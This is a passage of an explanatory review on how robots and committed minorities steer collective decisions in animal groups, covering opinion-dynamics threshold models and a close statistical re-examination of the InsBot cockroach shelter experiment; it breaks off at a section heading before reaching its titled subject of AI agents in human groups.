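# How Robots Steer Animal Groups, and What This Implies for AI Agents in Human Groups

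## Mixed groups and the ways a machine can steer them

Many animals that live in groups make choices together. Cockroaches gather under one of several shelters, a shoal of fish takes the same arm of a maze, and a swarm of honeybees moves into a single cavity. Since the 2000s, biologists and engineers have put robots into such groups to test whether a few machines can change what the whole group does. Researchers now ask the same question about AI agents in groups of people. An artificial agent steers a group if it changes the distribution of the group's choices or movements from what it would be without the agent. The definition refers to a distribution because the same group can behave differently from one trial to the next. If a group of cockroaches picks the left-hand shelter in half of all trials, and in four out of five once a robot joins, the robot has steered the group, even though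 nobody could tell from a single trial whether it made the difference.

### How a group chooses without a leader

Suppose two equally good restaurants stand side by side, both empty. The first couple to arrive picks one more or less at random. The next people look through both windows and go in where somebody is already eating. By nine o'clock, one restaurant is full and the other has a single table of customers. Nobody organised this, and on another evening the other restaurant might have filled up.

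Biologists call an outcome like this a collective decision, which is a choice between options that a group makes together, often with no leader. Positive feedback drives it, meaning that the more members have chosen an option, the more others join it or stay with it. Full tables provide negative feedback by sending late arrivals next door, which keeps the process from running on indefinitely. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012) reviews many such cases. Panicking ants with two identical exits mostly crowd through one. Honeybees facing two identical targets at the hive entrance concentrate their attack on one, because every sting left behind gives off an alarm scent that draws more bees. German cockroaches are less likely to leave a shelter the more company they have there. The animals in these groups don't have to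 compare the options or even know about both.

Jeanson and colleagues work through the cockroach case with a model small enough to follow by hand. The animals sit under two shelters, and in any given second each one leaves its shelter with probability

$$Q = \frac{\sigma}{k + X^{\eta}}$$

where $X$ is the number of animals under that shelter, $k$ is how attractive the shelter is in itself, $\eta$ is how steeply company matters, and $\sigma$ sets the overall pace. They use $\sigma = 0.06$ and $k = 6$. Now take 26 animals, split 14 to 12 between two identical shelters. With $\eta = 2$ the fuller shelter loses animals at a rate of about 4.2 per thousand seconds and the emptier one at 4.8, so the small lead grows. With $\eta = 1$ the rates are 42 and 40, and the lead shrinks back towards an even split. Their simulations, a thousand runs for each setting, come out the same way: at $\eta = 1$ neither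 shelter wins, and at $\eta = 2$ the animals pile up under one of them, with chance deciding which. So a liking for company doesn't produce a collective decision by itself. The response to company has to be steep enough.

A particularly steep version is the quorum response, a sharp rise in an individual's chance of copying a choice once enough others have made it. For example, one diner in a restaurant window persuades few passers-by to come in, but six persuade nearly everybody. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* lists quorum responses in ants, honeybees, bats, meerkats, macaques and human crowds whose members follow one another's gaze, among others. Groups may also be able to agree without such a steep response. In *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality*, Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) found that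 if members can stay neutral for a while, by abstaining from a vote or drifting to the back of the group, a consensus can form even when each of them uses simple linear reasoning and considers at most one other individual at a time.

Feedback can also lead a group to choose an option that its members would mostly reject alone. Forest tent caterpillars, tested singly, strongly prefer a nutritionally balanced food to an unbalanced one. In groups they get stuck on whichever food they discover first, because they follow one another's silk. Jeanson and colleagues attribute this to amplification that is too strong and too fast. A machine can exploit the same mechanism without winning over every animal, if it can tip a near-even split early on and leave the animals to amplify the difference among themselves. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches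 to Control Self-organized Choices*, argue on these grounds that a small number of artificial companions can be enough. But because the response is steep, a lone deviant well below the quorum attracts almost no followers.

### From dummies to robots that respond

The idea of fooling animals with artefacts is older than robotics. The review *Active interactions between animals and technology* (Papadopoulou, Ball and colleagues, 2025) opens with Niko Tinbergen, who in 1948 held wooden gull heads in front of herring gull chicks. The chicks pecked at the red spot on the wooden beak just as they did at the one on a parent's beak. Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz, another founder of the study of animal behaviour, used many such dummies, and the results suggested that an animal often responds to a few simple features and ignores the rest. Later researchers played back recorded calls and videos or displayed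 painted and stuffed models. Patricelli's (2010) encyclopedia article on robots treats them as a continuation of these playback experiments, with movement and touch added.

Most early moving replicas used open-loop control, in which the artificial agent follows a fixed programme whatever the animals do. The method is still useful. In *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012) mounted replica sticklebacks on a nylon line and used a motor to pull them through a tank at four centimetres per second. Under closed-loop control, the artificial agent senses the animals and adjusts its behaviour to them. *Interactive Robots in Experimental Biology*, by Krause, Winfield and Deneubourg, describes this as a cycle of observing the animals, choosing a response and having the agent carry it out, after which the animals react and the cycle repeats.

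A human operator can watch the animals and decide what the robot does. Patricelli's team controlled a robotic female bowerbird remotely from a hide and made it startle while a male was courting it. Krause and colleagues point out that the timing then depends on the operator's judgement, and that the operator sees the male from a different angle than the robot does. Other robots respond to animals without an operator. Engineers had a wheeled robot herding ducks by 2000, and in 2007 Halloy and colleagues released robots that could tell cockroaches from other robots and stayed under a shelter longer when others were there. Responding automatically to fast-moving animals takes a good deal of equipment. *How to Blend a Robot within a Group of Zebrafish* (2018) describes using three computers to track the fish, drive the robot, analyse the data and recalibrate the robot's behavioural model during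 the experiment.

A mixed group is a group of living animals (or people) and artificial agents that respond to one another. Similar terms include "mixed societies", which Horsevad, Kwa and Bouffanais (2022) use in *Beyond Bio-Inspired Robotics* for robots with live animals, and "hybrid societies", a keyword of *Hybrid Life* (2022) by Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues. A shoal of fish with a replica on a motorised line is a borderline case, because the replica influences the fish but they don't influence it. Papadopoulou and colleagues formally distinguish the two kinds of interaction, using "biohybrid system" for two-way and "biohybrid method" for one-way.

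A robotic lure is a replica, moved by a robot, that animals are meant to treat as a conspecific, a member of their own species. It has to resemble a real animal only in the ways that matter to the group. The cockroach robots wore filter paper soaked in cockroach scent, while a zebrafish lure, according to *How to Blend a Robot within a Group of Zebrafish*, must look somewhat like a fish, behave like one and react to social cues. Social integration means that the animals respond to the robot much as they respond to one another. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, compare this to a Turing test with the animals as judges, and would accept a robot's programme as one workable account of the interaction if the animals treat the robot as they would a living partner and no human is directing it. That standard is demanding, and in practice social integration is a matter of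 degree.

It also matters how stubborn the machine is. An informed minority is the few members of a group that prefer a particular goal but still respond to the rest. The term comes from studies of animal groups without machines. Toulet, Gautrais and colleagues (2015), in *Imitation Combined with a Characteristic Stimulus Duration Results in Robust Collective Decision-Making*, trained one animal to walk off and stop, and watched its untrained companions decide collectively whether to follow it. A committed agent never gives up its choice, whatever the others do. The replica on the line is committed because nothing the fish do can turn it round. The cockroach robots were an informed minority, because they favoured the lighter of two shelters but sometimes followed the insects into the darker one. A committed agent can't be drawn away from its choice like this, but the group can leave it behind.

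### Three routes to steering

A machine can steer a group by joining it as an apparent member, repelling it as an apparent predator, or changing the surroundings where the animals choose. *Social Integrating Robots Suggest Mitigation Strategies for Ecosystem Decay* (Schmickl, Szopek and colleagues, 2021) outlines versions of all three, using mobile robots that lead by attraction or herd by repulsion and grids of fixed devices that act on nearby animals.

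Joining works through the animals' habit of copying one another. When it makes the group move, the machine is leading, which is to say that it moves the animals by being followed. Counting agents is straightforward here, at least on paper, because each robot is one member among others. Four robots in a group of sixteen make up a quarter of it, and the interesting question is how far that share can fall before the effect vanishes. But one robot need not carry the weight of one animal. Halloy and colleagues deliberately matched the scent on each square centimetre of robot to that on a live cockroach, since in their model a stronger scent means more influence per robot. A committed replica may also pull harder than a robot that lets the group change its course. (Smart collars belong here too. A collar that keeps a cow inside a boundary controls only its wearer, and the others stay put only in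 so far as they follow that cow. Krause and colleagues note that farmers usually need to equip just a small fraction of the herd.)

A machine can also steer a group by repelling it, which doesn't require the animals to accept the machine. *Solving the shepherding problem* (Strömbom, Mann and colleagues, 2014) describes the sheepdog's job as one individual making many unwilling ones move in the same direction. One dog can herd more than 80 sheep according to *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments*, and hundreds or sometimes thousands according to *Robot Collection and Transport of Objects*. Every sheep that can see the dog reacts to it directly and at nearly the same moment, so the number of dogs needed depends on how far the threat reaches and on whether the sheep bunch together when frightened. The dog is therefore not a minority in the same sense as four robots in a group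 of sixteen, and comparing the two ratios doesn't show that predators are more efficient.

Fear also has after-effects. In laboratory studies that Papadopoulou and colleagues summarise, a robotic bass frightened invasive mosquitofish so badly that weeks later they were feeding differently, had lost weight and were less fertile. The experimenters intended these effects as pest control. Schmickl and colleagues use only methods that raise animals' stress no higher than it gets in normal life, so they rule out robots that mimic predators.

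A machine can steer animals by changing their surroundings, for example by making one spot warmer or darker, without a disguise or a threat. The best-developed example is the use of heated devices among young honeybees. The number of machines matters least with this method, because a lamp over one of two shelters is a single device whether ten animals are choosing or a thousand. Its effect depends on how much of the place it alters and how strongly. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as interaction between animals and machines. Papadopoulou and colleagues exclude effects that pass through temperature or light, to concentrate on machines that act on behaviour directly. Schmickl and colleagues include them, and they have a reasonable case where the device senses the animals and adjusts to them, since the influence then runs both ways even though it travels through warm air or wax.

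### A test for steering

A group with a robot in it can behave oddly for many reasons. To show that the robot steered the group, the group's choices must differ from those of a control group without the robot, and the change must spread between the animals rather than come from each one reacting separately to an odd object.

Experiments that compare mixed groups with animal-only groups can either replace some animals with artificial members or add artificial members to the group. Halloy and colleagues replaced animals with robots, so both kinds of group had sixteen members. This holds group size constant but leaves fewer animals to influence. Ward and colleagues kept the number of live fish fixed and added replicas, which makes the group larger and can alter a collective decision by itself.

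It is harder to establish that influence spreads from one animal to another. Jeanson and colleagues ran their cockroach model with one shelter ten times as attractive as the other and with $\eta$ set to zero, so that the simulated animals ignored one another. Most of them still ended up under the better shelter, which an observer would have taken for a collective decision. To avoid this mistake, Jeanson and colleagues propose first offering two identical options. Independent animals then split about evenly, while animals that respond to one another gather mostly at one option, which varies from trial to trial. The same mistake is possible in every robot experiment. If each animal is separately curious about the robot, or separately afraid of it, the whole group will shift even though the animals have not influenced one another.

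The stickleback experiment is an example of passing the test. Ward and colleagues let groups of one, two, four or eight fish choose between two identical arms of a tank. Zero, one or two replica fish moved down one arm, past a dish of bloodworms that the fish could not see from where they started. Each combination was run twenty times. In the groups of eight, 75 of 160 fish went to the food with no replica, 105 with one and 123 with two, so the choices clearly differed from the control. Without a replica, groups of four and eight tended to go the same way together far more often than they would have if each fish had chosen independently. Single fish followed a single replica in all twenty trials, but only about two thirds of the fish in groups of eight did. If the fish had ignored each other, they would have followed the replica at the same rate in groups of any size. The evidence that they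 were responding to a threshold is somewhat weaker. A quorum model with settings from an earlier experiment matched the approach to the food in every combination, but for groups of eight, a model with a more gradual response fitted only slightly worse, and the data could not rule it out.

The test applies differently to the other routes. Every sheep reacts to the dog individually, so the question is whether the flock moves together because the sheep also respond to one another. *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments* argues that they do, and that sheepdogs have learned to exploit this. The question is harder to answer for bees on a heated floor, because warmth attracts a solitary bee too. Schmickl and colleagues address this by using one term in their model of bee clusters for bees that stop on their own and another for bees that stop after bumping into others, which makes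 it possible to ask how much of a cluster comes from social behavior.

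## What theory predicts about how small a minority can be

Experiments with replica sticklebacks showed that the number of artificial agents needed to steer a group depends on the group they join. Researchers can't run an experiment for every size of group and every kind of agent, so they have built models in which they can vary both. In some models, animals move through space, and an informed minority pulls the others towards a goal. In others, members of a group switch between two options, except for a few committed agents. Depending on the model, steering the group can take a single member, a third of the group, or everyone.

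### Leaders that nobody recognises

In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated animals that travel together without signalling. The animals cannot tell which others know the way, or whether any do.

At each step, a fifth of a simulated second, an animal first checks whether a neighbour is too close. If one is, the animal turns away from it and ignores everything else. If none is, it moves towards the neighbours within its range and turns to match their direction. These rules give it a social direction $d$, an arrow of length one, and an uninformed animal simply goes that way. An informed animal also has an arrow of length one, $g$, pointing towards its goal, and it goes in the direction

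$$d' = \frac{d + \omega g}{|d + \omega g|}$$

where $\omega$ is the weight it gives to its own goal. Suppose the neighbours are heading north and the goal lies due east. With $\omega = 0$ the animal goes north. With $\omega = 0.5$ it turns about 27 degrees towards the east, and with $\omega = 1$ it splits the difference at 45 degrees. Every animal also makes small random errors and can only turn so fast.

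Couzin and colleagues ran 400 simulations for each setting and measured accuracy as how closely the group's direction of travel matched the goal. Accuracy rose with the share of informed animals and then levelled off. Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed animals to reach the same accuracy. They note that in real honeybee swarms about 5% of the bees guide the rest to a new nest.

They found this by simulation and gave no formula for it, but a simplified calculation shows why it should happen. Take a group of $N$ animals that stays together, with $n$ of them informed and $\omega = 0.5$. The group is heading slightly off the goal, by a small angle $\theta$. Each informed animal closes a third of that gap per step, which moves the average heading of the whole group by $n\theta/3N$. Meanwhile the random errors of the $N$ animals partly cancel, so that their average has a variance of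 only $\sigma^2/N$ per step, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one animal. Correction and error balance when

$$\overline{\theta^2} \approx \frac{\sigma^2/N}{2n/3N} = \frac{3\sigma^2}{2n}$$

and $N$ has dropped out. What counts is the number of informed animals. Five of them keep a group of 500 on course as well as they keep a group of 50, although they make up 1% of one and 10% of the other. They do pay in speed, since they turn the larger group ten times more slowly. The calculation ignores the chance that the group splits, and it treats all the animals as if they could see one another, so it explains the direction of the effect and not its exact size.

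It also depends on the other animals having no preference, so the leaders only have to overcome random error.

In Couzin and colleagues' model, one very determined leader could not do the work of several. In groups of 50, raising $\omega$, the weight informed animals give to their preferred direction, made little difference to accuracy with one informed animal or with 25. With five, it improved accuracy a great deal but also made the group more likely to break up, because informed animals that pay too little attention to their neighbours leave them behind.

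### When informed members disagree

Couzin and colleagues then gave two small sets of informed animals different goals, in groups of 100. With five animals in each set, the group travelled in the average direction if the angle between the goals was small, and towards one goal at random if it was large. With six against five and a large enough angle, the group mostly went in the direction of the six, even though the other 89 animals had no preferred direction and none could count how many were on each side. When two sets of ten differed only in how accurately they knew their direction, the group tended to follow the more accurate set.

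Robots added to such a group, together with any animals that already favor their destination, need to outnumber only the animals that want to go somewhere else. If the animals with preferences are evenly split, one extra robot might decide where a group of 100 goes.

But those simulations gave both sides equally strong preferences. *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, 2011) simulated a group in which six animals preferred one target and five preferred another. It fixed the strength of the majority's preference at 0.3 and raised the minority's above that. As the minority's preference grew stronger, the group increasingly chose the minority's target. According to a University of Bristol summary, this happens because animals tend to follow what looks like the prevailing view, and those that hardly yield to others make their own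 view look more common than it is.

When Couzin and colleagues then added uninformed animals, the majority of six regained control. Uninformed animals have no preferred direction and respond to numbers, so they amplify even a small majority. As their number grew, this effect peaked and then slowly faded, until random noise outweighed both sides' preferences. In a simpler network version of the model, a minority with a strong enough preference won regardless of the number of uninformed members.

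They tested the prediction on golden shiners, a schooling freshwater fish. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to a yellow one, then added zero, five or ten untrained fish, with 18 trials of each. Shiners already like yellow, so the five had the stronger preference without special treatment. With no untrained fish, the five determined the group's choice, but the six increasingly prevailed as more untrained fish were added. When the six were trained to yellow instead, they won 39 of 54 trials, and untrained fish made no difference. The amount of data is modest, but the bias toward yellow strengthens the case, because the untrained fish presumably shared it and still shifted the decision to the blue majority.

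Uninformed followers help a minority when nobody opposes it, because they will go along with anyone. When a larger side opposes it, they help that side, unless the minority is stubborn enough to win regardless. This is why the two studies can seem to disagree.

### Members that never give way

The weight $\omega$ sets how open an informed animal is to influence. If $\omega$ keeps rising, the animal becomes a committed agent, and in the movement models it then risks losing its group. Most theory about committed agents comes from physicists who study how opinions spread, and in their models commitment doesn't carry this risk because nobody can leave. They often call committed agents zealots. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the term first described agents that could be talked out of their opinion and later drifted back to it, but now usually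 means agents that never change.

Two simple cases show how much depends on the way the others respond. Let $z$ be the share of the group committed to option A, and $a$ the total share choosing A, including the committed agents. Everyone else starts on option B. In each round, every member reconsiders once on average.

In the first case, an uncommitted member that reconsiders picks one member at random and copies it. Members on B make up $1-a$ of the group and meet an A with probability $a$, so A gains $a(1-a)$ per round. Only uncommitted members can leave A. They make up $a-z$ of the group and meet a B with probability $1-a$. The change in A's share is therefore

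$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(1-a) - (a-z)(1-a) = z(1-a)$$

This is positive for any $z$ above zero until everyone has chosen A, so there is no threshold. Even a 1% minority eventually brings the whole group to A, in a time proportional to $1/z$. With $z$ at 1%, half the group has chosen A after about 70 rounds and nine tenths after about 230. An experiment stopped after 50 rounds would find only 40% on A. Physicists call this rule the voter model, and Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, solved it with committed agents on one side or both.

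In the second case, a member picks two others at random and switches only if both hold the other option. Its chance of switching now rises with the square of the share it sees, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2(1-a) - (a-z)(1-a)^2 = (1-a)\left[2a^2 - a(1+z) + z\right]$$

If $z$ is greater than $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, about 17%, the bracket is always positive and A takes over. If $z$ is smaller, the bracket is zero at two values of $a$. A stops spreading at the lower value and can't reach the higher one, a tipping point, without help.

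With $z$ at 10%, A's share gets stuck near 11.5%. In a group of 1,000, that is 100 committed agents and about 15 recruits. Each round, roughly 12 of the 885 members on B switch to A, and roughly 12 of the 15 recruits switch back because they meet pairs of members on B. If some outside event pushed A's share past the tipping point of 43.5%, the group would complete the switch to A on its own.

These cases are illustrations, and 17% is not a forecast for fish or people. The two groups differ only in how their members respond to one another, but that difference raises the minority needed from any share, however small, to more than a sixth. *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (Mobilia, 2015) derived the same threshold and also covered members who wait for three, four or five others to agree. The threshold is almost a third when members wait for five.

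A group's influence can also grow more slowly than its size, so that each added member contributes less than the one before. In *Breaking co-existence*, Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) let the chance of switching rise with the share to the power $q$, so that $q = 1$ and $q = 2$ are the two cases above. They found that when $q$ is below 1, no number of committed agents short of the whole group brings everyone over. This is because when only a few members still hold B, each of them is unusually persuasive, and they win people back as fast as they lose them.

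A committed minority can still have an effect here. With $q$ set to one half in the same equation, a committed tenth raises A's share from 10% to about 59%, where it settles, and there is no threshold to cross. But a group like this drifts towards an even split whenever both options are present, so the committed tenth raises the level at which A settles by only about nine percentage points.

The evidence is mixed on which curve human groups follow. Kitching and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Bibb Latané that gave powers of about 0.24 and 0.46, and studies of how languages spread that suggested 1.31, on the other side of the line. In animals, the shelter choices of cockroaches and the quorum responses of sticklebacks suggest the steep kind of curve.

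### Why published thresholds range so widely

The most quoted threshold is 10%. It comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which used a version of the naming game, a model of how a population settles on a common word. Each member holds A, B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of the options it holds. If the listener already has that option, both of them drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it. When a committed agent says A to a member holding only B, the member therefore ends up holding both, and it needs to hear A again, before someone says B, to convert.

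Xie and colleagues calculated a threshold of 9.79%. Just below it, about 65% of the group still holds B alone, and just above it everyone ends up holding A. They found that the time to agreement grows only logarithmically with the group's size above the threshold, but exponentially below it.

Small changes to the model's rules shift the threshold. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), it falls to about 7% when only the listener updates its view after each conversation. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when members differ in how committed they are. The threshold also falls when the uncommitted members hold many different opinions, according to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), because the minority no longer faces a united majority. In *Propensity and stickiness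 in the naming game* (2014), Thompson, Szymanski and Lim varied the conversation rules more generally and still found a threshold.

| How uncommitted members respond | Committed share needed to win over a very large group | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one random member | Any share | Mobilia and colleagues |
| Switch if two sampled members agree | 17.2% | Mobilia |
| Switch if three agree | 25% | Mobilia |
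| Switch if four agree | 29.5% | Mobilia |
| Switch if five agree | 32.6% | Mobilia |
| Influence grows more slowly than numbers | No share is enough | Kitching and colleagues |
| Naming game | 9.8% | Xie and colleagues |
| Naming game, only the listener updates | About 7% | *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* |

The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40% for the size of the minority across models and empirical studies. These figures describe different rules and sometimes different outcomes, so they should not be read as conflicting estimates of the same quantity.

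The 2012 paper *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* shows that the size a minority needs depends on the outcome being measured. In its model, members sit on a grid and change their minds under the influence of their neighbours, and the group swings between long spells of "yes" and long spells of "no". A committed 1% made the spells on its own side clearly longer, and the results did not confirm a 10% minimum. The minority changed the distribution of the group's choices without winning anyone over permanently, which is enough for steering.

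### Share or number

The thresholds above apply to very large groups. In a finite group, chance alone will eventually carry a minority past its tipping point, and the time this takes depends strongly on group size. For example, when members switch to an opinion that two others share, the threshold is 17%, so a committed minority of 10% is well below it. If members follow Mobilia's rules exactly, one committed agent in a group of ten still wins over the other nine after about 160 rounds on average. Two in a group of 20 need about 670 rounds, and ten in a group of 100 need tens of millions.

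A minority below the threshold has practically no chance of swaying a hundred animals, but the same share might sway a group of ten if the trial is long enough. Experiments with robots often use groups of ten or twenty, so a success there with a tenth of the group is weak evidence that a tenth would be enough in a swarm.

Mobilia, Petersen and Redner found that when a group has committed agents on opposing sides and everyone else simply copies others, the group's average split matches the split among the committed agents. Six against five, for example, gives the six about 55% of the group. How far the group strays from that average depends on the number of committed agents, and hardly at all on the size of the group. With eight on each side, the split typically stays within about 12 percentage points of even, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. With one on each side, every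 split is equally likely. A lone robot that could win over a whole group of followers therefore can't do so if a single animal is equally committed to the other option.

Random behaviour has a similar effect to opponents. Suppose that members copy one another as in the first case, but each uncommitted member also flips a coin between A and B once every hundred rounds. A committed 1% then brings A to about 75% of the group instead of the whole group. If the members flip their coins once every ten rounds, A reaches only 55%. A minority has to be large compared with the rate at which the others change their minds at random, and a very small one has little effect. In a small group, though, a minority below the threshold has a chance of succeeding because of randomness.

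### What the models leave out

Most of these models let every member meet every other, but real animals respond mainly to those nearby, and people to those they know. Limiting contacts in this way seems to change the threshold only modestly in the naming game. In *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013), the threshold falls as members have fewer links. In *Opinion Dynamics and Influencing on Random Geometric Graphs* (2014), where members link to those close by, the threshold is the same as in a fully mixed group, but a minority below it has more effect when links are few.

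The order in which members choose may matter more. Miller, Garnier and colleagues, in *Both information and social cohesion determine collective decisions in animal groups*, trained golden shiners to associate food with either a floor colour or the direction of stripes on a wall. Mixed groups of 16 then chose among three arms of a maze, one of which had both features. When their training conflicted with the choice of most fish ahead of them, the second to fifth fish followed the majority 64% of the time, and later fish did so 82% of the time. The group's decision was usually settled by the time the eighth fish chose. A model that considers only the minority's share of the group would predict the same effect for a robot that chooses third as for one that chooses fourteenth.

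Miller and colleagues also found that a model in which the fish both use one another as sources of information and avoid being alone fitted the data clearly better than one in which they only use one another as sources of information. In the better model, the appeal of an arm is multiplied by $1 - \alpha/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of fish already there and $\alpha$ is about 0.93. An empty arm keeps only 7% of its appeal, an arm with one fish keeps about 53%, and an arm with two keeps 69%. The first companion makes an arm more than seven times as attractive, and the second adds less than a third to that. If fish treat a robotic lure as a companion, the first lure to enter an empty arm should have a much larger effect than the ones that follow it.

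## Robots among cockroaches

One companion under a shelter hardly delays an American cockroach's departure, while four or five keep it there for minutes. Golden shiners choosing an arm of a maze show the opposite pattern, with the first companion counting for much more than the second. Cockroaches are a good test of whether a few machines can steer a group, because a handful of robots could supply the companions a cockroach needs to stay. Halloy and colleagues needed about 600 three-hour trials to develop such a robot and run their experiments with it. Theirs is probably the best-known case of robots steering animals by joining them, although the comparison behind that reputation includes only 44 group decisions.

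### A robot that smells like a cockroach

The robot, called InsBot, was a box 41 mm long and 30 mm wide and covered about twice the floor area of a cockroach. It didn't look like an insect. It could detect walls, measure how dark a shelter was, and sense cockroaches and other robots within about four centimetres.

Cockroaches recognise one another mainly by using their antennae to detect waxy compounds on the body surface. The team washed these compounds off adult males with a solvent, soaked filter paper in the extract and wrapped each robot in the paper, leaving only the sensors uncovered. They then measured how long insects and robots stayed in contact in the open. Two cockroaches stayed together for 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 seconds for a cockroach and a scented robot. Contact between a cockroach and a robot treated only with solvent averaged 2.5 seconds and never lasted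 more than ten.

There is convincing evidence that cockroaches respond differently to scented and unscented robots, but weaker evidence that they respond to scented robots as they do to real cockroaches. The second finding rests on only 24 contacts with scented robots, and the durations varied so much that a sizeable difference could easily have gone undetected. In Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds*, Halloy said that getting the insects to accept the robots was the hardest part of the work, and that they avoided robots without the smell.

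### What the groups chose

Each trial took place in a round arena one metre across, under bright light. Two plastic discs, 15 cm wide, hung 3 cm above the floor and served as shelters. Layers of red film on the discs controlled how dark it was underneath. The researchers compared groups of 16 cockroaches with groups of 12 cockroaches and 4 robots, ran 30 trials of each kind, and recorded where the cockroaches and robots were after three hours. They changed the paper on the floor before every trial so that no scent trails remained, and they used each insect only once.

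In the trials with two identical dark shelters, the robots had the same preference for darkness as the cockroaches. A trial counted as a clear choice if the group split between the shelters more unevenly than would be likely if each member had picked at random. Groups of only cockroaches made a clear choice in 20 of 30 trials, and groups of cockroaches and robots did so in 28 of 30. In those 28 trials, an average of 75% of the cockroaches and 85% of the robots ended up under the same shelter.

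So the robots not only blended in but also made the groups more decisive. The difference between 20 and 28 is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.02). But some of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Their totals for the mixed groups add up to 376 individuals under shelters across the 30 trials. Only 360 cockroaches took part, so the totals must include robots. Four robots that tend to gather make an uneven split more likely even if they have no effect on the insects.

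In the second experiment, the robots preferred the lighter of two shelters (100 lux against 75). Halloy and colleagues report that, among the groups that made a clear choice, 27% of those without robots chose the lighter shelter, compared with 61% of those with robots. Readers can calculate the counts from the test statistics in the paper's supplement.

| State after three hours | 16 cockroaches | 12 cockroaches and 4 robots |
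|---|---|---|
| Clear choice of the dark shelter | 16 | 9 |
| Clear choice of the light shelter | 6 | 13 |
| No clear choice | 8 | 8 |

Thirteen out of 22 is 59%, not 61%. The published percentage would fit 14 out of 23, so one trial is in doubt.

Halloy and colleagues found a highly significant difference between groups with and without robots, but their test treated the 16 to 6 split without robots as the cockroaches' exact behaviour, when it is itself an estimate from 22 trials. A Fisher exact test, which treats both sets of trials as samples, gives p ≈ 0.07 for 13 out of 22 and p ≈ 0.04 for 14 out of 23. In these trials, the robots raised the light shelter's share by about 32 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a few points to about 60.

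The evidence that the robots steered the groups is therefore decent but not overwhelming. The evidence that they reversed the groups' preference is weaker, because groups with no preference could easily produce 13 decisions against 9.

The mixed groups also contained four fewer insects that liked the dark. In *Group Living Enhances Individual Resources Discrimination*, cockroaches chose between a dark and a light shelter without robots, and a larger share settled under the dark one in larger groups. But the differences between groups of 10, 16 and 30 were not significant, so having four fewer insects probably explains little of the shift. A better control would have been four robots that preferred the dark, tested with the same unequal shelters.

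In the nine trials where the group chose the dark shelter, the robots settled there too, against their programmed preference. They stayed longer wherever they had company, so they joined the cockroaches once enough had gathered in the dark. A plain lure could not have responded to the cockroaches in this way, and this response is the best evidence that influence ran in both directions.

### Why company keeps a cockroach in place

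Halloy and colleagues counted how often cockroaches entered each shelter and found no difference between dark and light, at about 24 entries each. A cockroach doesn't seek out the dark shelter. It wanders in and out of both and leaves the dark one a little less readily. The chance per second that it leaves is

$$Q = \frac{\theta}{1 + \rho\left(\frac{x + \beta r}{S}\right)^{n}}$$

where $x$ is the number of cockroaches under the shelter, including the one in question, and $r$ is the number of robots there. $S$ is the number of cockroaches the shelter can hold, about 30. $\theta$ sets how fast an animal would leave if company had no effect, and it is 0.44 per second for the dark shelter and 0.544 for the light one. The constants $\rho = 4193$ and $n = 2$ determine how strongly and how steeply company matters. The weight of one robot relative to one cockroach is $\beta$, and Halloy and colleagues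 set it to 1.

The mean stay is $1/Q$. For a cockroach alone under the light shelter, $x$ is 1 and $r$ is 0, so the denominator is $1 + 4193/900$, or about 5.7. The leaving rate is then 0.096 per second, and the mean stay is about 10 seconds. With four robots beside the cockroach, $x + \beta r$ is 5, the denominator rises to about 117, and the mean stay is 216 seconds, or more than three and a half minutes. With all 16 members of a mixed group under the shelter, the mean stay would be about 37 minutes.

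The formula came from observations of real cockroaches under a light shelter, and it follows them reasonably well, except for one or two animals.

| Cockroaches under the shelter | Mean stay observed (seconds) | Mean stay from the formula (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 59 | 79 |
| 4 | 125 | 139 |
| 5 | 250 | 216 |
| 6 | 333 | 310 |

A lone cockroach is therefore much less likely to settle. In *Group Living Enhances Individual Resources Discrimination*, fewer than 22% of isolated cockroaches were under a shelter after three hours, compared with more than 70% of those in groups.

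The formula also helps with the question of whether the robots' influence spread from insect to insect or each cockroach was simply attracted to the scented robots. The second is possible, since *Conspecific and heterospecific cueing in shelter choices of Blaptica dubia cockroaches* reports that chemical traces of other cockroaches are enough to draw individuals of another species to a lighter shelter than they would normally choose. If four robots sat permanently under the light shelter and the cockroaches responded only to them, the measured rates of entering and leaving would put about three of the twelve insects there at any moment. If the cockroaches also responded to one another, as they do, there would be about seven. In this calculation, more than half of the gathering comes from insects keeping each other in place.

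Halloy and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of each condition with the same equations. Simulated mixed groups chose the light shelter in 60% of decisions, almost exactly as in the experiment. Simulated groups without robots chose the dark shelter in 89% of decisions, compared with 73% for real groups. The model therefore overstates the cockroaches' own preference for the dark shelter, and some of the close agreement for mixed groups may be luck.

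Datteri (2021), in *The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics*, argues that experiments of this kind don't explain social behaviour. In his view, the cockroach study established that groups tend to gather in the light when their robots prefer light, but this regularity still has to be explained. That seems right about the experiment by itself. The model goes some way towards explaining the regularity, though, because its constants came from watching individual insects and robots enter and leave shelters, not from fitting the group choices it was supposed to reproduce.

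### Number or persistence

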